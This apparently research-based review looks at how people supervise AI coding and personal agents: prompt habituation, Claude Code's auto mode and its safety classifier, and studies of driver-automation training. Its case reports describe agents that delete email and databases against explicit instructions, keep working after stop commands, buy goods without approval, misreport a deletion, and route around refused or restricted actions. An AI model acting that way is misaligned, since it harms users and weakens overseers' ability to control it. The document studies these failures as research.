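The user studies lasted between an hour and a week. Companies that run agents can follow the same accounts for hundreds of sessions and see how supervision changes once an agent is part of ordinary work. But their records show what people clicked and typed, not what they believed or whether they formed their habits on a chatbot. Most of the records come from programming, where people can test the result and usually restore an earlier version.

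### More automatic approval and more interruptions

The most detailed public record is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

Experienced users also stopped the agent more often. Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced people about 9%.

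Anthropic interprets the two trends as a switch from one kind of supervision to another as users gain experience. On this reading, new users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, possibly because they have learned when to look.

The increase in interruptions is small in absolute terms. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* pointed out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical session has about four turns, so at the two rates, newcomers interrupt roughly once every five sessions and experienced users once every three.

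Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Several other explanations fit the same figures. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and that Claude Code's settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each action. Longer turns could also explain the figures, because someone who interrupts once an hour on average will interrupt a larger share of turns if each turn lasts longer, even without watching more closely. Measuring interruptions per minute would help to settle this.

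The people at the far end of the graph are also unusual. The graph includes only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so a person had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750. These people may have been more willing to trust the agent from the beginning.

The number of interventions is a poor measure of oversight. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because there were fewer problems.

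These records don't show which habits newcomers brought from chatbots. Interruptions could be rare because users expect the agent to wait for their next message, or because they read every permission prompt. Most turns were also short enough to hide the difference between agents and chatbots, since a user can wait out the median turn of about 45 seconds much as they would wait for a chatbot's answer.

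### Rejecting plans and approving commands

In Anthropic's August 2026 report, users rejected 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. The higher rate for plans makes the 3% look less like general carelessness.

The two rates do not measure attention directly, since most individual requests may deserve approval, and a user who likes most of a plan may reject it to get one change. But the contrast shows that the same population of users will object when Claude gives them something they can read and have reason to dispute.

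Experience with chatbots may even help users review an agent's plan, because the plan is text in a chat window and they have often read chatbot drafts and asked for changes. Chatbots don't give them similar practice at judging requests to run a command. The benefit for reviewing plans would be positive transfer in Osgood's sense, but nobody has tested it, and programmers also learn to criticise plans by reviewing their colleagues' designs.

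In Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users also made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). When the user seemed to be an expert on the task, each message led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Experts' sessions were also about twice as likely to end in success backed by evidence such as passing tests. A model estimated both expertise and success from the transcripts, so these measures are rough, but they suggest that giving the agent more freedom can go together with knowing the task well.

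Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents on their own projects, then examined discussions among developers on Reddit. They found that some developers cope with the demands of supervision partly by concentrating their effort on planning, while others have other agents do some of the checking or turn advice they keep repeating into reusable instructions.

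Interviews with 17 developers who used agents at work help explain why (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits before the work began, planned it with the agent and reviewed the result afterwards, but they rarely watched the agent while it worked. Two said that correcting it midway was inefficient and unreliable, and one of them preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

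When reviewing the result, some developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. One said of the steps between plan and result, "I don't care what it does in between." This saves a lot of reading but works only if the agent follows the plan. If it doesn't, the user has checked a description of work the agent didn't do. This is the plan-to-execution part of the gap that Passi and Singh describe between goal, plan and execution.

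Other developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests are much quicker to check than code, but they cover only what their author thought to test. If the agent wrote both, the same misunderstanding can affect the tests and the code. One developer therefore wanted people to review the tests and take full responsibility for them, and thought nobody would then need to read the code.

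Both shortcuts resemble the habit of judging a chatbot by its reply, because developers check something easy to read instead of the work itself. But relying on tests is much older than chatbots, and one developer described going through an agent's code the same way as a colleague's. The developers also knew that agents could depart from instructions. One said that an agent sometimes "tries to go on a tangent and do its own stuff". So at least some of them were probably not acting on a false belief. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts a necessary adaptation, because agents produce more output than anyone can read.

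Some developers also checked more carefully when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, and another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. Quick glances made more sense for those tasks than they would for work an agent does through the night.

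### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how well people review individual requests. The testers thought they were in a coding study and didn't know which behaviour was being evaluated, though they knew they were being evaluated. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

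Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automated check used in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the check would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

A company published this study of its own product to explain why it was making that product the default. The commands were clearly dangerous, so they were probably easier for the automated check to detect than many real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what an employee wanted. In those misses, the check usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the employee had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems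 themselves.

The testers also had little to lose, because any folder a command deleted in the test environment belonged to someone else and probably contained nothing important. Some testers may have noticed the planted command and reasonably decided that it did not matter. Each tester saw only one such command, so the study cannot distinguish people who never looked from people who usually looked but missed this one.

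Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, and a model graded the harm. People working on riskier systems may have preferred manual approval, which would make its rate higher even if both methods worked equally well.

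### Habituation or an older habit?

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout the session.

A decline within one session fits habituation better than a habit carried over from earlier tools, which should cause trouble from the start. But the testers may also have grown tired or come to believe the prompts were harmless. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different testers. Unless the command's position was random, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

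Habituation during the session also explains only a small part of the problem. Testers missed about 83% of the commands early on and about 95% later, so most of the failure was present near the beginning, when the effect of an older habit could be visible.

Ordinary chatbots have no permission prompts, so they are an unlikely source of a habit of clicking "approve". People have had far more practice with cookie notices, software installers and earlier agents. Chatbots could instead have taught the testers that a command on the screen does nothing until someone copies and runs it. But the testers may equally have failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened in a test environment. The study had no comparison group without chatbot experience to separate these possibilities.

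Some approval prompts are hard to judge even when read carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that did not make its effects clear. In one case, the agent asked to run setup.py, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the file contains. The study covers only reports of damage, so it cannot be used to estimate how often approvals go wrong.

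People did much better in an experiment with plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven.

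This is more than four times the testers' rate, but the tasks were very different. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language, and more than a third of the actions went beyond the request. The participants had also just answered questions about when an assistant should ask permission. Some of the extra actions were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of people allowed. Only 21% allowed the public post. Even so, the result shows that people can distinguish between actions when permission prompts are few, clear and often worth refusing.

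Another of Yan's results does not fit a simple account of habituation, in which people who see fewer prompts review them more carefully. One group first set a standing rule to allow, forbid or ask about each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action by hand.

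Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected. The groups are not perfectly comparable, because people who chose "never" for an action received no prompt about it, and Yan assigned some later participants to the group with rules instead of at random. But even counting the actions that their rules blocked automatically, the group with rules let through more unrequested actions than the others.

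Reviewers of agents' code also become more approving over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied public software projects in which agents propose changes and a person decides whether to accept them. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals over about seven months in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

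In January, people reviewing for the same projects approved 30.7% of agents' proposals and 37.8% of those written by people. By June, the approval rate had risen to about 39% for agents' proposals but fallen to 29.1% for human ones, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient.

Yu and colleagues go too far when they conclude from rising approvals and falling comments that habituation is the best explanation. Reviewers usually comment when they find something wrong, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Developers improved these agents during 2025, and the study didn't measure code quality. The proposals stayed about the same size, but they could have improved without getting shorter.

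Reviewers' early decisions are more informative about old habits. At first, they approved agents' work less often than people's, so they don't appear to have arrived with too much trust in AI. But the data don't record whether they had used chatbots, and a lower approval rate doesn't necessarily mean they found more mistakes.

People who use agents also report paying less attention over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar.

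Some of their inattention was selective, however, as it would be if they were saving effort sensibly. More than three-quarters (76.6%) checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% looked harder at unexpected requests. Other interviewees blamed deadlines. One described having three hours to deliver something and not reading any of it.

Salerno and colleagues warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because a person may click "allow" out of fatigue or pressure to finish. The rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users calls for the same caution, because some may have decided to trust the agent while others may just have wanted the prompts to stop.

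The survey relies on self-reports, and 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully. Some of them probably overestimate their care, since 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, although the groups and conditions were different.

### When silence changed its meaning

Habituation makes people worse at answering prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic made most of the prompts disappear, which creates a different risk.

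Until then, Claude Code normally asked for permission before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction that can do almost anything on a computer). Users therefore could not start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* noted. From August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set something else. Hall (2026) reported the change in *PSA* that day. On October 22, Anthropic announced that the following week auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans.

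The meaning of a quiet screen now depends on the setting. The table follows Anthropic's descriptions of the two settings and leaves out any standing rules the user has added.

| What Claude wants to do | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Edit a file in the project | Asks the user | Goes ahead without the second model's check |
| Run a shell command that could do damage | Asks the user | Goes ahead if the second model allows it |
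| Continue after a refusal | The user knows, having refused | Usually looks for another way, or asks the user |

With manual approval, a user who saw no prompt could assume that Claude had changed nothing. In auto mode, no prompt may mean that the second model has allowed several commands, that Claude has edited files without needing approval, or that the second model has refused an action and Claude is trying another way. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one refusal.

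This is the clearest case in the records where mode confusion could arise, and chatbot habits may be involved. Chatbot users learn that nothing happens while the system is quiet. With manual approval, that belief was still nearly true of Claude Code, because Claude had to stop and wait before making a change. A person could therefore have used it for months before the change of default showed that the belief was wrong.

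Users could make either of the mistakes that earlier research on cockpits and cars identified. Some may not know which mode they are in, for instance because they dismissed the notice about the new default. Others may know they are in auto mode but believe that the second model checks everything, including edits to their project files.

Switching from auto mode back to manual approval can leave some commands unchecked. By June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let Claude run almost any program. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules so that the second model can check the commands they cover, but the rules apply again as soon as the user changes to another mode. Someone with a rule that allows all Python programs might switch to manual approval to be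 more careful, and Claude could then run a Python program with neither a prompt nor an automated check.

There are also good reasons to expect little confusion. Anthropic announced the change and showed a notice in the product, whereas Boeing gave pilots no such notice when it added MCAS. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes an on-screen mode indicator in one of the main programs that developers use with Claude Code. A quarter of interactive sessions had already started with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These users had already worked with an agent that acted without asking, and auto mode added a check they had not had before.

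The users most at risk are those who had approved each action and relied on the prompts to tell them what the agent was doing. People with two accounts may also have trouble. Anthropic at first left auto mode off by default for its Enterprise plan, so a developer could have had manual approval at work and auto mode at home, like the pilots whose airline flew several versions of one aircraft.

When an agent stops asking for permission, its user may not be able to tell why. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests while debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the person concluded that it had found a way around the refusals. It may instead have found a method that needed no permission. The person understood the setting but could not tell which had happened.

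Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments. A user who is used to these questions could take their absence as a sign that the agent isn't uncertain.

No published study appears to have measured how the new default affected users' beliefs or supervision, so mode confusion remains a plausible but unproven risk.

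Anthropic could learn a lot by repeating its February analysis with people who joined after August 14, whose default settings no longer encourage them to approve each action. If they interrupt about as often as experienced users did before, the old default probably explains much of the earlier difference between new and experienced users. If they still interrupt only 5% of turns, many will be neither approving actions beforehand nor stepping in afterwards. That could reflect a chatbot habit, trust in the automated check or a sensible wish to save effort. To tell these apart, Anthropic would also have to ask users what they think Claude was doing while nothing new appeared on screen, because its logs don't record what users believe.

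## Case reports of agents that outran their users' expectations

Logs don't record what users believed, but people whose agents have done damage sometimes publicly describe what happened. Readers can use these accounts to trace a failure from what the user expected to the check that did not work, but not to estimate how often such failures happen.

### An inbox cleared against instructions

In early 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had OpenClaw tidy a test inbox for several weeks. The agent did well, so she gave it access to her real inbox. She asked it over WhatsApp to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduced her post about what happened next, with a screenshot of the exchange.

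The agent started deleting mail in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on. She typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and she ran to its host Mac mini to end the program.

Yue had expected the agent to keep following her instruction. She says the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses older messages, and that this removed the instruction. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, a rule in the agent's memory file would have survived compaction.

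That explanation is likely but not certain. Yue had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her telling another user that she might have missed some. The agent also gave a conflicting account. When Yue asked whether it remembered being told not to act, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question contained the instruction, so the answer is poor evidence of what was in the model's context during the deletions.

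She had also expected a typed message to stop the agent, and the code almost fully accounts for why none did. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the software had previously aborted a run only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". None of Yue's messages matched, though a bare "stop" should have worked.

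Within days the developers added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and the release notes from OpenClaw (2026) also list "do not do that". Neither document mentions Yue, but the additions cover all three of her commands, and the Openclaw Newsletter of February 25 reported both the incident and the new phrases. A bare "wait" aborted a run in February but is missing from the phrases OpenClaw now documents, so someone who learned it then may find that it no longer works.

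Both of Yue's expectations are on the list of chatbot habits, but she gave a different explanation. In a reply quoted in Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, she wrote that she had become overconfident because the same routine had worked on the test inbox for weeks. On that account, her trust came from this agent's success at an easier task, not from a chatbot. She also didn't need a chatbot to learn to say "stop don't do anything", because that would have worked on a human assistant.

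Accounts of the damage also differ. The agent reported having "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds of emails. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes more than 200 as irreversibly deleted. Archived mail is not lost, and most mail services keep trashed messages for a while, so the loss may have been smaller than the headlines implied.

### Limits that existed only in words

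An agent can also violate an instruction it still has. In July 2025, a company founder using Replit's coding agent declared a freeze on code and actions and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. The agent deleted the company's live database, then reported that it had done so without permission during the freeze.

The freeze was only a request to a model that could still delete the database. As Wang and colleagues put it, an agent weighs a typed prohibition against its other instructions, and nothing prevents the agent from violating it. Experience with chatbots could lead someone to rely on typed rules, because a chatbot that breaks one does no damage beyond a bad answer. But software teams declared code freezes long before chatbots existed. The founder also kept repeating the instruction, which suggests some doubt that the agent would obey it. This account is second-hand, and the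 agent's confession adds little to it.

A smaller incident shows a chatbot habit more clearly. A journalist asked Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on the journalist's card. A chatbot without tools can answer such a request only with information, so its users never have to add "but don't buy any". Still, most people would also expect a human assistant to come back with a list, so the journalist's wording was reasonable. The failure was that Operator did not ask for approval before paying.

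In other cases the user's habits hardly matter. An agent in the programming tool Cursor was doing a routine task for the company PocketOS when it used an access key that was meant for managing web addresses but also allowed deletion. In about nine seconds, the agent erased the live database and all the backups stored with it. Even a user watching every line could not have read, understood and stopped the command in that time, so someone needed to limit the key's permissions beforehand.

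### A request that never ended

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several OpenClaw agents email, chat accounts and broad control of their own virtual machines. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail. One researcher wanted to see whether an agent could be drawn into an endless loop.

A researcher first asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing changed. Ash waited about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped. After this attempt failed, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch whether that file went out of date. Ash started two background programs, one to update the file and one to monitor it, but gave neither a condition for stopping. It announced "Setup Complete!" and the conversation moved on while both programs kept running.

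When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly answered that they would waste resources and make it hard to shut everything down later. It left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version.

A chatbot user could easily read "Setup Complete!" as the end of the work, but the researcher was trying to cause a loop and did not misunderstand. The request was also for monitoring with no stated end, so a program that never stops is a fair reading of it. The case shows how a passing request can start a process that the user's next message will not stop, but it provides no evidence about what an ordinary user would have believed.

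The same study also describes the opposite mistake, in which an agent's owner overestimated how independently two agents were acting. The owner saw them replying to each other, panicked and shut one down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. The incident gave the researchers the idea for an experiment in which they told two agents to keep answering each other. That exchange lasted at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), roughly the length of a short novel.

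These agents also seldom started anything on their own. Scheduled jobs often failed to run, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act alone. Someone who assumed that they did nothing between messages would usually have been right, which can reinforce a risky habit.

In another case from the study, a researcher who was not the owner of the agent Ash asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, so after the researcher approved a reset, it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner caught the error by opening the mailbox on the provider's website and finding the message still there.

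### An ignored suggestion becomes a preference

In the cases above, the user at least typed something. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a user does not respond to an assistant's suggestion.

In one test conversation, the assistant suggests choosing audiobooks read by the author over those read by celebrities. The user changes the subject and asks when a passport expires. LangMem, a program that gives agents a long-term memory, then records that the user prefers books read by their authors. When the user later asks for another audiobook, all four language models tested follow the supposed preference without checking, and one explains its choice as "per your preference for author narration over celebrity reads".

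Chen and colleagues built 160 such scenarios, each in three versions. In one the user accepts the assistant's suggestion, in another the user ignores it, and in the third the assistant never makes it. An agent passed a pair of tests only if it acted after the suggestion was accepted and asked first after it was ignored. With four memory systems, the models passed 0% to 23% of the pairs. When they could read the full conversations instead, they passed 3% to 14%.

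A low score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent took unauthorised actions, because an agent that always asks would fail every pair. The comparison with the third version is more informative. An ignored suggestion made the agents 9 to 38 percentage points more likely to take the suggested action than no suggestion did, depending on the model and the memory system. Chen and colleagues also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents stored an ignored suggestion, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time.

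Users can normally decline a chatbot's suggestion by ignoring it, a habit that is not among the six but perhaps should be. In a public collection of chatbot conversations, Chen and colleagues found that 24.3% of the assistant's proposals got no response. When a user ignores a persistent agent's proposal, however, the agent can end up with a standing instruction that the user has never seen.

A program wrote the users' side of these conversations and every purchase was simulated, so no person's habits were tested. The models were also small and inexpensive. Even a newcomer to AI would not expect silence to count as consent. The check that failed was in the software, which did not track who had proposed what or whether the user had agreed. After Chen and colleagues added a record of this and a check before important actions, one model's rate of unauthorised actions with LangMem fell from 44%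 to 8%, with no change in the users' behaviour.

### When the overseers are specialists

Anthropic's staff have failed to notice some of their agents' actions. In October 2026, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one of its models had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

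A simpler explanation than ignorance or old habit is that a company running large numbers of automated tests cannot have someone read each one promptly. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which fits this explanation better because it protects outsiders even when nobody is watching. Ignorance is a poor explanation because professional testers know that agents act. Old habit is harder to exclude, because pilots in the simulator study by Sarter and Woods sometimes failed to use knowledge they had.

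### What the catalogues add

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of damaged or exposed files. In 28 of them, as in Yue's case, an instruction had dropped out of the model's view during a long session. In 38, the agent ignored an instruction that was still in view, as Replit's agent appears to have done.

Poor review by the user contributed to 105 of the 290 reported cases, the model's errors to 168, and weaknesses in the surrounding software to 218, so poor supervision was rarely the only cause. Only 158 reports describe confirmed harm. The others describe a demonstrated attack or a flaw that had not yet hurt anyone.

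Some supervision failures have nothing to do with chatbots. One person turned off Cursor's deletion protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The person may have forgotten the setting, as Degani forgot the cruise control, or may have thought the risk was worth taking.

Where the reports made clear how quickly users noticed the harm, 83% noticed it immediately, but people can report only harm they have noticed. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, so a user who relied on its messages would have had no warning.

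The catalogue by Wang and colleagues is larger and also covers chatbots and voice assistants. They selected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted the failures into 12 kinds. Some incidents fell under more than one kind. They rated autonomy as low in 453 incidents, where the user took part in each step, and as high in 242, where the system led and the user mainly delegated, approved or watched. All 12 kinds occurred at both levels. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for six of the kinds.

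| Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The system did more than the user asked | 38% | 38% |
| Nobody noticed the error before it had further effects | 25% | 16% |
| The user could not easily pause, redirect or limit the system | 10% | 15% |
| The user could not tell what the system was doing | 4% | 8% |
| Permission given for one purpose spread to others | 4% | 12% |
| The user saw the problem but had no time to act | 1% | 22% |

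Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of such differences, because journalists' interests shape the databases and most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent. The last row still shows a striking difference, because a chatbot's user usually carries out the action and so has time to reconsider. The first row suggests that users of simpler tools had already met systems that did more than they were asked. One student asked an image generator for a more professional headshot and got back a picture with lighter skin and blue eyes. The lower share of unnoticed errors at high autonomy could mean that errors such as a deleted database are hard to miss, or that agents' less visible mistakes are never recorded as incidents.

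Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how someone has set up the agent as well as on the model. The cases support this. But their method could not have identified users' habits as a cause, because they classified what people were able to do and deliberately avoided inferring what anyone was thinking.

Selective reporting affects all of this evidence. Yue's deleted emails became news because of her job, and the same accident in an accountant's inbox might have gone unrecorded. The search also missed relevant cases within the two databases. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had set aside and found 23 that belonged in the catalogue, which suggests that about 230 were missing in total. Nobody knows how many agent sessions ended without trouble, so no failure rate can be calculated from either catalogue.

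Hindsight also makes users look more careless than they were. Tom's Hardware called it "borderline guaranteed" that the agent would eventually forget an instruction given only in the chat. But Yue's routine had worked for weeks, and she had no particular reason to think that a bigger inbox would make the agent lose her instruction. Hindsight can also distort users' own memories of what they expected.

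Neither database records how many actions the agent took after the last human input, whether it had to stop for approval, or whether anyone could undo the result. Researchers testing for chatbot habits would also need to know what the user expected and which AI tools that person had used before.

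## What training has changed in drivers, pilots and AI users

Training can change what people know about a system, how confident they are, or what they do with it, and a gain in one does not necessarily bring a gain in the others. Most of the trials described here taught drivers to supervise systems that control a car's speed or steering. Nearly all measured knowledge, but fewer also measured what the drivers did afterwards.

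### What drivers teach themselves

Most drivers receive no formal instruction in partial driving automation systems and learn by trial and error, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025). *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (2022), an earlier foundation study of how well drivers learn this way, followed 39 people who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control and tested their understanding six times over six months.

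On average the drivers improved, mainly by learning more about what the system could not do. But the improvement came from those who knew a lot about the system. Those who knew little did not improve, and some did worse on the last test than on the first. AAA's *When It Comes to New Vehicle Technology, Practice Doesn't Make Perfect* (2022) describes a small, potentially dangerous group who knew little but were highly confident. Drivers falsely believed, for example, that cruise control would react to traffic cones, steer the car and work in any weather.

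Ordinary driving could easily produce this gap between confidence and knowledge. Every uneventful trip can make a driver more confident, but a driver who never comes across a cone in the lane has no chance to find out that the car won't stop for it.

The researchers also compared the owners with two groups from an earlier study. After six months, the owners understood cruise control better than drivers who had received only nominal training, but less well than drivers who had attended a brief, intensive hands-on session. Their driving simulator results also fell between those of the two groups.

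This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the study did not randomly assign drivers to own a car or attend the session. AAA attributes only part of the trained group's knowledge to the session. Among the owners, test scores did not predict how well they handled difficult situations in the simulator, though the pandemic had reduced the number who took part. The study is therefore better evidence that experience leaves gaps in drivers' knowledge than that a short session closes them.

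### Practising with failures

Trainers can expose people to a system's limits early. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (2023) summarises a simulator study in which 16 people who had never used adaptive cruise control drove with it in four sessions about a week apart. Researchers randomly assigned them to face either routine challenges only, such as slow vehicles ahead, or rare ones as well, such as a car straddling two lanes.

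Drivers who experienced the rare events understood the system as well after one session as the others did after four. Both groups kept improving, but the drivers who had experienced these events stayed ahead throughout. The sample of sixteen people was very small, and the published findings cover drivers' knowledge, so they don't show whether these drivers would have braked sooner on a real road.

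Practice with failures is not necessarily better than a good description of them. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, randomly divided 36 drivers with no experience of these systems into three groups of 12. One group read extracts from owners' manuals, and another read a short illustrated guide on a tablet. The third used a simulator to drive through eight situations that showed the systems' limits, including fog, a sharp curve and a car braking hard.

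All three groups learned a lot. In the manual group, scores on multiple-choice questions rose by about 49 percentage points and were still 46 points above their starting level up to a week later. Simulator practice gave no significant advantage over the guide, and the simulator group's immediate gain on true-or-false questions was smaller than the manual group's. Together, the two studies suggest that practice with failures teaches people more than uneventful practice, but that a clear explanation may teach them the same facts just as well.

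The last test came straight after a drive on real roads, which may have refreshed the drivers' memories. During that drive, the group that had read the guide switched on lane keeping 1.40 times as often as the manual group, and cruise control 1.45 times as often. Zhang, Guo and colleagues call this safer use. But drivers who switch a system on more often could equally be relying on it too much, and the researchers did not measure whether drivers switched the systems off in the right places.

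### From a test to a simulator

Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?*, tested an online course on when drivers can safely turn on a highly automated car's self-driving system. The course showed 20 video clips of roads. After each clip, drivers decided whether conditions were suitable for using the system, then read the correct answer with an explanation. The researchers matched 96 British drivers in pairs. One driver in each pair only read a nine-page owner's manual, and the other also took the course.

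Scores on a test with 20 different clips rose by 8.00 points with the course and 2.77 points with the manual alone. The course group then averaged 17.77 out of 20. However, conditions were unsuitable in 17 of the 20 clips, so a driver who rejected every road would have scored 17. The clips in the course had the same imbalance, which could have taught people to reject roads by default.

The drivers' explanations suggest that they learned more than that. After training, 39 of the 48 people who took the course cited poor lane markings as a reason not to use the system, compared with 24 of the 48 who read only the manual.

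The same researchers then tested drivers' decisions in a simulator, in *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters* (2023). They randomly assigned 45 people to receive no training, read a manual for about 15 minutes, or spend about 45 minutes on an expanded version of the course. Each person drove on two roads suitable for the automation and three unsuitable ones, and decided whether to turn it on.

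Both trained groups made more correct decisions than the untrained group. They turned the system on about as often as the untrained group when conditions were suitable, so they had not just learned to avoid using it. People who took the course did much better on the video test than the manual group, reported less mental effort and gave fuller reasons, but they did not make more correct decisions. With 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

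All three groups had trouble with the potholed road. Eleven of the 15 untrained drivers wrongly turned on the automation there, as did eight who had read the manual and ten who had taken the course. None of those ten mentioned the road surface when explaining their decision. They may have known that potholes were a problem but failed to notice them. Similarly, a user may know that an agent shouldn't email outsiders but overlook an unfamiliar address in a permission prompt.

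### Better knowledge without better decisions

*Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports two larger experiments at Pennsylvania State University. In one, 60 people watched a video about three systems: adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, and partial automation that combines speed control with continuous steering. A third of them also learned about drivers' own mistakes, such as trusting the car too much. Another third received the correct answers, with explanations, to a test they had taken before the video.

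The table shows the average gain in each group's test scores, in percentage points.

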